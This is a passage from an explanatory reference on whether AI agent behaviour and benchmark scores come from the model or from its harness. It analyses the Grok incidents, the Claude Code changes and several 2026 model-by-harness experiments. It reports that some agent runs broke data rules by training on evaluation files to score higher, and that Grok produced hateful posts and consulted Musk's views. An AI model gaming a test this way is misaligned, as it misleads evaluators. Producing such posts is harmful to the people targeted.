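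xAI mentioned no test of the lines on another model, so the role of Grok's own disposition remains open. There are reasons to suspect that it had one. None of the eleven lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so that content had to come from the weights, from the posts or from something Grok had looked up. Where Grok echoed an extremist post, the post may be explanation enough. But Engadget reported that some Nazi references came without any prompting, and an instruction to match the user's tone does not explain those well. Musk wrote at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a habit than a piece of old code. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, because developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. His point applies to most language models, though, and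 so it can't explain why Grok in particular did this.

In March 2026, Grok again produced racist posts in response to users' requests, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). xAI had deleted the July instructions eight months earlier, so Grok could evidently produce such posts without them. But both the model and its prompt may have changed in the meantime, so this does not replace the missing comparison.

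xAI's own wording also supplies a standard that the model may have failed. The company complained that Grok matched the tone of hateful threads instead of "responding responsibly or refusing to respond". Evidently it expected Grok's values to prevail over an instruction about style. If training was supposed to ensure this, the old lines triggered the failure and the model was also at fault by xAI's standard. If other lines in the prompt were supposed to ensure it, xAI had given the model conflicting instructions. The statement does not settle which.

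### What published prompts can and cannot show

The July incident revealed a gap in the remedy xAI had adopted in May. The public could read the prompt file, but code was adding text to the prompt before it reached the model. Someone who reran the published prompt on 8 July would have tested a different input from the one the model received. An evaluator needs the complete text of the request, saved when the harness sends it.

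This also leaves some doubt about the "politically incorrect" line. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists dated edits to the published prompt for one of Grok's functions on X. According to that list, xAI deleted the line on 9 July and added a similar one on 12 July that allowed politically incorrect answers if they were well substantiated. So xAI did not consider the line dangerous by itself. It may still have made things worse in combination with the old instructions, but xAI published no test of that.

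Outsiders could compare the published prompts on the same model themselves. The New York Times did so through the API, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The newspaper gave Grok the prompts xAI had used at different times and asked it 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. With the May prompt, Grok declined to judge whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it named the left. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers overall.

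By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, while its answers to about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompts therefore moved a single model's answers in both directions. Testing the same prompts on another company's model would show whether its answers also move both ways.

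### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

On 9 July xAI presented Grok 4, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The displayed reasoning included a search of X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, and the answer was "Israel". In another user's run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

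The visible prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all parties to a controversy, but no instruction to seek Musk's opinion, and the search tool's description did not mention him. Willison got both texts by asking Grok for them, and he saw no sign that xAI was trying to hide anything. His best guess was that Grok 4 "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looks for Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. On 15 July xAI described much the same process. It added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

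In this case xAI itself attributed the behavior to the model. The revised prompt included a comment that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. The new line in the prompt was a stopgap. A prompt can suppress a habit that comes from training, so correcting a behavior by changing the prompt does not necessarily mean the prompt caused it.

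The harness still contributed. It supplied the search tool, and its prompt opened with a sentence identifying the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. An evaluator could remove that sentence and see whether the model stops searching for Musk. The evaluator could also give another company's model the same sentence and search tool. If that model also looked up Musk, a fairly ordinary inference from the prompt would explain the behaviour without any special loyalty in Grok's weights.

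Search results complicate both experiments because they change from day to day. xAI found that Grok 4 searched the web when people asked for its surname, and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme from the previous week's scandal. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity (quoted in Willison, 2025). *No, Grok, No*, a LessWrong commentary, suggests that one partisan answer came from the few sources Grok had retrieved rather than from its prompt. To separate these causes, an evaluator should save the search results and give every model the same ones.

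The table lists the comparisons that anyone is known to have made for each incident.

| Incident | Same model, earlier instructions or settings | Another model, same instructions or settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Anthropic, before the change; no scores published | Two models affected; no scores published |
| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Anthropic fixed the bug; no scores published | Two models affected; no scores published |
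| Claude Code, instruction to write less | Anthropic: 3% difference on one evaluation | Anthropic: the same difference in a second Claude model |
| Grok, May 2025 | No results published; outsiders lack the instruction | None published |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, with ablations and replayed threads; no numbers published | None published |
| Grok 4 and Musk | xAI added an instruction; no rates published | None published |

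The right-hand column, which covers comparisons with other models, is nearly empty because a company has little need for them when restoring the old prompt is enough to get its product working again. These comparisons matter more to people deciding whether to use the same model in their own harness, because they would get the model's dispositions without the old prompt.

### Cause and responsibility

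Anthropic and xAI each make both the model and the harness, so they are still responsible when the cause is in the harness. This is true even when there is no bug. The lower reasoning effort worked as designed, and Anthropic had measured the slight loss of quality in advance. Anthropic was responsible for the decline because it chose the default, even though every user could change it. It accepted responsibility for all three changes and reset its subscribers' usage limits.

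xAI's explanations for May and July put the cause in the same layer but describe different failures of management. In May, someone evaded the review of prompt changes, so the questions are why that was possible and who did it. In July, an update revived instructions that the company had abandoned, and nobody had to break a rule for that to happen. The two are easy to confuse. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation for May.

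In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers focused on what xAI could have prevented. They asked which safeguards the company had introduced after May, whether it had followed a different process before the two updates, and whether its evaluations had given any warning. xAI's July statement describes extensive testing before it connects a new model to the bot, including tests of the prompt against the kinds of users found on X. It does not mention whether the upstream code change went through the same tests. A swap test could not answer that question, which depends on the company's records rather than the model's behavior.

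The same experiments would have identified the same trigger if another company had written the old instructions and sent them to Grok through the API. That company would then have been responsible for its instructions, and xAI for how Grok was disposed to respond to them.

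## One model in several harnesses: controlled experiments

Investigators of the incidents at Anthropic and xAI could compare at most two sets of instructions, each with two models. In 2026 several research teams made much larger comparisons by running every model in every harness on the same tasks. Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other, because the harness accounts for almost all of the differences in score in one and very little in the other.

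### Two grids with opposite results

Zhang and colleagues, the team that described the harness as a controller, published their grid in May 2026. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects, in which the agent has to repair the code and the tests from the original fix grade the repair. They picked three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard and built three harnesses of increasing sophistication:

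- The minimal harness appends every step to the context, passes on raw error messages and does not retry failed tool calls.
- The improved harness summarises older steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries after temporary faults.
- The full harness does all this and also checks each step, detects repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

An agent could take up to 50 steps per task, and each combination went through all the tasks twice. These are the average percentages solved:

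| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The other grid is from October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) introduced a corrected version of a benchmark with longer programming tasks, and used its 642 tasks to compare three harnesses that programmers already use. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each combination of model and harness got one counted attempt per task, with 50 minutes and no limit on steps.

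| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Changing the harness changed every model's result in the first grid by at least 8.5 percentage points. In the second grid, it changed the results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by less than 2 points each and for Inkling by 7.5.

### Splitting a grid into parts

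Statisticians have a standard way to divide up the differences in such a grid. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *r* as a sum:

*y*(*m*, *h*, *r*) = μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*) + γ(*m*, *h*) + ε(*m*, *h*, *r*)

Here μ is the average of the whole grid. The model effect α is the model's average minus μ, and the harness effect β is the harness's average minus μ. The interaction γ is what remains of a pairing's average after subtracting μ, α and β, and ε is the difference between a single run and its pairing's average. The interaction is the same quantity worked out earlier for four cells, extended to a grid of any size.

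GPT-5.4 in the minimal harness, for example, scored 55.0. The average across the whole grid is 58.1. GPT-5.4 averages 0.9 above that across its three harnesses, and the minimal harness averages 4.9 below it across its three models, so the expected score for the pair is 54.1. The interaction is the 0.9 by which the actual score exceeds the expected one.

Each effect's share is the sum of its squared values over all cells, divided by the total sum of squares. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the shares add up to exactly 100%.

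| Share of the differences between cells | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2.9% | 80.3% |
| Harness | 87.6% | 8.8% |
| Interaction | 9.5% | 10.9% |

Both columns are this reference's own calculations, not published figures. The left one uses the nine averages in the first grid. The right one rescales shares that Dan and colleagues published in a different form. Of the variation in single pass-or-fail attempts, they attributed 31.7% to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the harness and 0.36% to the interaction. The remaining 65.0% mixes rerun noise with anything peculiar to how one model or harness handles one task, and the two can't be separated with a single attempt per combination. Comparing their 0.29% with the 87.6% would be misleading, because averaging over 642 tasks removes most of the variation between single attempts.

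Zhang and colleagues summarised their own grid differently, by averaging the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which came to 18.48 squared points. The variance across models within a harness averaged 2.37, so the ratio was 7.8 to 1. The same calculation reverses the order for the second grid, giving about 3.7 for harnesses and 16.8 for models. Wang and colleagues proved that both averages include the interaction between model and harness, so the ratio understates how unequal the two effects are. Without the interaction, the harness effect in the first grid is about 30 times the model effect.

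### Why the shares disagree

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) on the leaderboard used to select them, so the model share was bound to be small. They also deliberately made their harnesses unequal, to vary how well the harness keeps an agent on track. Dan and colleagues, by contrast, used harnesses that are finished products whose developers have already fixed the obvious weaknesses, and one of their three models, Inkling, is clearly weaker than the other two.

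The shares can depend heavily on a single row. Without Inkling, the second grid's shares become 33% for the model, 17% for the harness and 50% for the interaction, and all three then describe differences of a point or two. The first grid is less sensitive, since the harness still has a 71% share when the minimal harness is removed.

The step limits also differed. Fifty steps is not many for a hard repair, and Zhang and colleagues saw agents in the minimal harness run out of steps after finding a plausible fix. A harness that wastes fewer steps has an advantage under such a limit. The second grid had no step limit. Also, models that already solve about 97% of the tasks have little room to improve in any harness.

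The 88% and 9% figures each describe a particular sample of models and harnesses under particular limits, so neither is a general measure of the harness's contribution. Similarly, the benefit of GCC's O3 setting depended on the memory layouts in the sample. Zhang and colleagues accept that their ratio isn't universal. They claim that for comparable leading models on long tasks, the variance between harnesses is often at least as large as the variance between models. They said that a grid with more variance between models would count against this claim. The closest test in the second grid is the comparison of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, where the variance is 0.47 between models and 0.38 between harnesses. These values are close, and the scores are too near the ceiling to settle the question.

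Two larger grids fall in between. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning up sales data, and gave partial credit for incomplete work. By the same calculation, the model accounts for 51% of the variation in the published scores, the harness for 11% and the interaction between them for 38%. Most of that interaction comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores collapsed in two of the harnesses. Without that model, the shares are 71%, 11% and 17%. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once, so some of the apparent interaction is random variation between runs.

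Wang and colleagues could separate the effects of model and harness because they ran five open-weight models in five harnesses three times each on 107 medical tasks. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and variation between reruns for 18%. But when the agent had to find a fact in a long patient history, the harness and interaction together accounted for 40%. When it had to complete a workflow across many clinical documents, most runs failed and variation between reruns accounted for 40%.

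### Could the ranking reversals be noise?

If model and harness interact strongly, the best model in one harness may not be the best in another, and we can learn little about a model from its rank. Zhang and colleagues found six reversals in nine comparisons, which they treat as evidence of interaction. They count a reversal when two models change places between two harnesses. For example, GPT-5.4 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3 points in the minimal harness but trails it by half a point in the improved one.

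Six reversals is the most this grid could produce. There are three pairs of models, and if a pair's order changes at all across the three harnesses, it changes in exactly two of the three comparisons between harnesses. Each pair therefore contributes either zero reversals or two. If the three models were equally good and chance alone ordered them in each harness, six reversals would occur in 17 of 36 equally likely cases, or 47% of the time, so the count is what one would expect from models that do not differ.

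The gaps themselves are small. Eight of the nine differences between models within a harness are 3 points or less, and the ninth is 5. A pass rate of about 58% over 200 attempts has a standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, of

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 points. This is a rough yardstick. It treats the two attempts at a task as independent, which makes the error look too small. It also ignores the fact that all the models faced the same tasks, which makes a comparison between them more precise than two separate scores would be. A proper test would compare the models task by task. But a gap of 2 or 3 points on 100 tasks is weak evidence that one model is better, and a change in its sign is weaker evidence still.

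However, the two runs of each combination never differed by more than 1 point, and they put the models in the same order apart from ties. The order may well be stable for these 100 tasks, though another 100 might give a different one. Such close agreement is odd, because if a rerun changes the outcome of about 7% of tasks, as is typical in a later study on the same benchmark, two runs of 100 tasks should usually differ by 2 or 3 points.

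The harness effect doesn't have this problem, since moving from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by at least 8 points in both runs. The first grid is good evidence that harnesses can change scores a lot, but not that they change how the models rank.

### Harness swaps against reruns

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared harness swaps with plain reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and ran every model again with nothing changed. Then they counted flips, meaning tasks that passed in one run and failed in the other. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median results were:

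| What changed between the two runs | Tasks that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

The agents' edits are consistent with this. On a similarity scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same source files, reruns scored 0.80, harness swaps 0.79 and model swaps 0.74.

Equal flip rates do not rule out a small, consistent advantage for one harness, because they don't show whether flips in opposite directions cancel out. Liu and Han tested for such an advantage on another 445 tasks with four of the models. They compared pairs of harnesses on the same model and could establish that eight of the twelve differences were within 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, and the data exclude an average difference of more than 2 points. These two are about as different as production harnesses get: Claude Code sends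 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

One of their results shows how easily a single run can mislead. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap by the usual test. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

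There were exceptions, and they pointed in opposite directions:

- With Qwen3.8-27B on the 445 tasks, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer than the other two harnesses.
- With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode solved 27 in each of two runs and mini-SWE-agent 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points.

A likely cause of the loss is how OpenCode handled long replies. Every harness capped the length of a single reply, but when a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Liu and Han then reran the 73 tasks where this had happened, using both the old cap and a larger one. With the larger cap, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which supports the explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

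The 14-point lead is harder to interpret. It is the largest of 21 differences on a small set of tasks, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true difference. On the 445 other tasks, the same model did about equally well in both harnesses. But the lead appeared in both runs, and Liu and Han found that OpenCode's results relative to the other harnesses varied more from model to model than chance would easily explain.

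An evaluator can also use their calculations to decide how many tasks a harness comparison needs. With 45 tasks, an evaluator would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time. With 445, they would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Anyone who reports a harness gain should at least run the old harness a second time and report the difference between its two runs beside the gain.

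For a team with one task of its own, the noise can be worse. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result on flights the agents had never seen. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Among runs that followed the rules, the median pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. To tell the agents apart reliably, a team would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

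Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Someone had to read the code the agents delivered to find these violations, because more runs alone would not have revealed them.

They also found an interaction between model and harness. Switching to a larger model raised the score by 0.0152 in the harness called pi, more than twice the gain in the other two. But when they scored the same programs on flights from the following year, they could no longer distinguish the gain in pi from the gains in the other two.

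### Tokens and money

Harnesses differ more clearly in how many tokens they use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, once each. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

That figure is probably too high, because the two harnesses report their tokens differently. OpenCode's count includes cached input, while Goose gives a single total with no breakdown. The published averages imply that Goose used fewer than 800 tokens per turn, which is hard to believe if its total covers everything the harness sends with each call. Yao and colleagues ran the same two harnesses on a separate set of tasks and counted all the tokens that passed through the API. OpenCode averaged 331,000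 tokens per task, about a third more than Goose's 249,000.

Liu and Han's cost figures are more reliable because they priced each run's tokens from one list per model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much, with no detectable improvement in results. The cost depends on how much the harness sends with every step, how much history it keeps and how many steps the model takes. Mini-SWE-agent sends the least per step, but it used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

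The harness's effect on cost also depends on the model. In the grid from Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. Cost also depends on how much of the input the hosting service caches. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that one job cost $0.08 per run in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code with the same model and host, and most of that gap came from differences in caching. A more expensive harness isn't necessarily better. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw, but it fully completed 25% of the tasks, compared with 31% in OpenClaw.

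### Tight context windows

When a capable model has plenty of room to work, swapping one mature harness for another usually changes the cost more than the pass rate. The large effects on pass rates come mostly from experiments where one of those conditions isn't met.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of one harness on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The control setting kept the whole conversation and stopped when it no longer fit in the context window. The other shortened older tool results as the window filled, kept the newest four in full, and intervened when the agent repeated a failing command. Everything else stayed the same, including a limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

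| Model | Context window (tokens) | Solved, control | Solved, shortened history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| Devstral | 20,480 | 22 | 53 |
| Nemotron | 20,480 | 16 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20,480 | 32 | 54 |

Lewis ran each setting once and so did not measure rerun noise, but noise can't plausibly explain the first row. The new setting solved 34 tasks that the control missed and missed only 5 that the control solved. Noise could account for the smaller gains, such as Nemotron's 9 extra tasks. The advantage disappeared in the widest window.

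The control is a weak baseline, however. It stopped when the context window was full, and when context was tight it took only half as many turns as the other setting. The experiment shows that an agent should not stop when the window fills, and Claude Code and OpenCode already avoid this by compressing the history automatically. Lewis did not compare the mechanical shortening with summaries written by a model.

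Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, made that comparison. They wrote a harness with removable parts and tested four models in 176 settings, once each. One of their methods deleted old tool results, another summarised them, and two more combined deletion with a way to retrieve what was gone. All four solved about equally many tasks. The models hardly ever used the retrieval function. What mattered was having some method at all, and how much it mattered depended on the window. These are averages over the four models on SWE-bench Verified:

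| Context window (tokens) | Gain from managing the history | Unmanaged runs that overflowed |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35.7 points | 78.7% |
| 64,000 | 15.9 points | |
| 96,000 | 5.5 points | |
| 128,000 | 2.7 points | 8.7% |

This happens even with a strong model. Nemotron-3 550B, the largest model in the study, solved 6.4% of the tasks in the smallest window without any management and between 51% and 58% with it.

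Wang and colleagues saw the same in their medical tasks. When they capped the input at about 65,000 tokens and switched off summaries, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on long browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%. The finished products, which ran with the models' normal context windows, summarised in only 2% to 5% of attempts, so summarising can explain only a little of the difference between them. Before crediting a harness for its handling of the context, an evaluator should check the logs for how often that part of the harness did anything.

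### Weak models and mismatched tools

Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less from harness to harness. Fan and colleagues' removable parts suggest why. Their harness normally asks the model to keep a written plan and offers it separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. They removed the plan, and in a separate test they replaced the tools with a bare command line. These are the percentages solved on SWE-bench Verified in the widest window:

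| Model | Plan and tools | No plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The smallest model depended on both aids. Without the plan, it ended 69% of its runs before editing anything, compared with 28% with it. For the two strongest models, the plan mainly saved money, because they spent fewer turns rechecking finished work. The largest Nemotron did better with the bare command line, and cost less than half as much to run.

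Mistral-Medium-3.5 matched the largest Nemotron with the full set of tools but scored 24 points below it without them. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Mistral scored somewhat higher without the tools than with them, though on only 89 tasks. What a model needs from its harness depends on its general ability, the habits it acquired in training, and whether the task suits those habits.

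A mismatch with the tools is often easy to spot, because the model calls tools that do not exist. When Fan and colleagues removed the file tools, the smallest Nemotron kept calling them, and two thirds of its runs on Terminal-Bench ended after such calls. In the grid from Yao and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, but calls to missing tools were too few to explain this gap of 39 points. The 261 logs from Goose contained 69 such calls, from only 33 tasks. Nearly all were attempts to read a file with a `read` tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used the command line. In several of the other logs, the model had reached the right decisions but kept reconsidering details without writing any files. Nobody has yet explained why it did this in Goose and not in OpenCode.

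Some harnesses hide their tools behind a search function to save context. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. In 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but called them directly by name, and the harness rejected the calls. The model recovered often enough that its average score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens. In the product harness Hermes, turning off tool search raised the same model's success on 12 browser tasks from 17% to 50%.

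An evaluator can attribute a rejected call, like a malformed one, from a single log, but can't tell from the log who should fix it. Adding a `read` tool to Goose would probably take its developers an afternoon, while changing the model's habit would take more training. The C++ committee faced a similar choice over adjacent variables and gave the job to whoever could do it with less effort.

When there are no rejected calls, an evaluator can look at missing answers, as the medical study also shows. On clinical calculations and patient histories, Wang and colleagues measured how often an agent delivered an answer separately from how good its answers were. In eight of ten cases, a model's average score on the questions it had answered in every harness differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 between harnesses. The share of questions it answered at all differed by as much as 54 percentage points. Some of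 the runs without an answer had hit a time limit, and others had stopped without writing the required file. An evaluator who counts these runs separately from wrong answers can see whether a low score is likely to improve in another harness before running a second grid.

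## Ranking models from agent leaderboards

Most people who compare models rely on public leaderboards rather than controlled grids, and these leaderboards lack many combinations of model and harness. A team at Princeton University tried to improve on them with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used specialised harnesses from earlier work on each benchmark. On three benchmarks they also ran their own generalist harness, which had the same general-purpose tools for every kind of task.

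### A gap of 48 points

Some of the largest gaps between harnesses appeared on 50 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. The specialised harness there was SWE-Agent, of which mini-SWE-agent is a stripped-down version. These are some of the percentages solved, from Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page:

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL's generalist harness |
|---|---|---|
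| o4-mini, low effort | 54 | 6 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 61 | 42 |

Zhang and colleagues cite the o4-mini gap as evidence that the harness often matters more than the model. They say such gaps are much larger than the spread between models within either harness. HAL's data contradict this, because scores within SWE-Agent range from 24% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at high effort, a 48-point spread that equals the o4-mini gap.

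Kapoor and colleagues did not diagnose the o4-mini gap. They used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks for mistakes, but not this one. A lack of basic tools does not explain the gap, because the generalist harness had a command line and a file editor and allowed up to 200 steps. On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, o4-mini at low effort scored 58% in the generalist harness and 48% in the specialised one, so the generalist harness was not bad for o4-mini in general.

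The collapse was worst for OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored 44% in one harness and 2% in the other, and o3 scored 46% and 0%, while no Claude model fell below 24% in either. These models can do the work, so scores near zero suggest a technical fault, such as repairs that never reached the grader, but this is a guess. Kapoor and colleagues mention that OpenAI had removed a setting from o3 and o4-mini that many harnesses relied on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 collapsed too. HAL publishes its logs, so reading them could settle the question. Until then, the 48-point gap shows that o4-mini and this harness failed together on this benchmark, but not which of the two needs fixing.

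In the logs it read, the team found faults unrelated to the models. One harness for TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, included actual test tasks in its worked examples. The team discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and discarded the results. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, the task instructions called for a blank answer if the model couldn't find the information, but the harness instructions called for an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some models then returned an explanation for abstaining, which the grader counted as a wrong answer.

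Smaller gaps on the 50-task set mean little, because HAL could afford only one run of most combinations. It ran Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-Agent twice and got 54% and 68%. The first score would tie Opus 4.1 with o4-mini at low effort, and the second would tie it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More tasks reduce this noise but don't remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked.

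### Signal and noise in a ranking

A leaderboard can be precise and still rank the wrong thing. Psychologists studied a similar problem in school exams. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and some pupils suit some examiners better than others. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book. Researchers can use it to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and then to predict how much a ranking would improve with more questions or examiners.

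The theory requires choosing what to rank. Lasting differences between the things being ranked are signal, and anything else that can change their order is noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied this to agents, with benchmark tasks as the questions and harnesses as the examiners. A harness that raises every model's score equally doesn't change their order, so it adds no noise to a ranking of models. The interaction between model and harness can change the order, and it counts as noise when ranking models but as signal when choosing a finished agent.

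For a complete grid with *t* tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is

*R* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*t* + *V*(model × harness)/*h* + *V*(rest)/(*t* × *h*)]

Each *V* is a variance. *V*(model) measures how much the models differ on average over all tasks and harnesses. *V*(model × task) measures how much particular models suit particular tasks, and *V*(model × harness) does the same for harnesses. *V*(rest) covers rerun noise and effects specific to one combination of model, harness and task. *R* runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the scores in the test and the models' true average standing.

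Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that are divided by *t*. With unlimited tasks, those terms disappear and leave a ceiling:

*R*(max) = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(model × harness)/*h*]

In an invented example, let *V*(model) and *V*(model × harness) both be 1, *V*(model × task) be 2 and *V*(rest) be 3.3.

| Harnesses | Tasks | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.64 |
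| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 6 | 17 | 102 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 | 0.82 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.86 |

Running ten times as many tasks in the same two harnesses raises the reliability by less than 0.03. Spreading about 100 runs over six harnesses instead of two raises it by 0.12, even though each harness then gets only 17 tasks.

### What HAL's data can support

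Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances from 29,923 HAL runs with 54 models and 13 harnesses, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The answers for the nine benchmarks depend heavily on the question:

| Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Would the order of fixed model-harness pairings hold on new tasks? | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Would the order of the models alone hold? | 0.148 | 0.841 |
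| Would two harnesses rank the same models alike on the same tasks? | 0.151 | 0.852 |

A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which agent to use even if it is a poor guide to which model is better. The measure in the last row, which Hardy and colleagues call inter-scaffold reliability, is lowest on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. This fits an earlier finding by Kapoor and colleagues that, on the same benchmark, Claude models did better in a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct.

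Adding similar tasks to a benchmark would do little to make its model ranking more reliable. Even an unlimited number would raise reliability by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only two of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, could get above 0.75 this way.

These estimates rest on only two or three harnesses per benchmark. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web's inter-harness reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so its two harnesses might rank models in almost unrelated ways or agree moderately well. For CORE-Bench Hard, which has the highest estimate, the interval runs from 0.631 to 0.947. The harnesses also have few models in common. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the study had 13 models, two harnesses and 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both harnesses. By the same calculation, two of the 24 models on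 the 50-task programming set ran in both, although HAL's public page now lists 15 such models. The estimates for these two benchmarks therefore depend heavily on statistical assumptions about the missing pairings.

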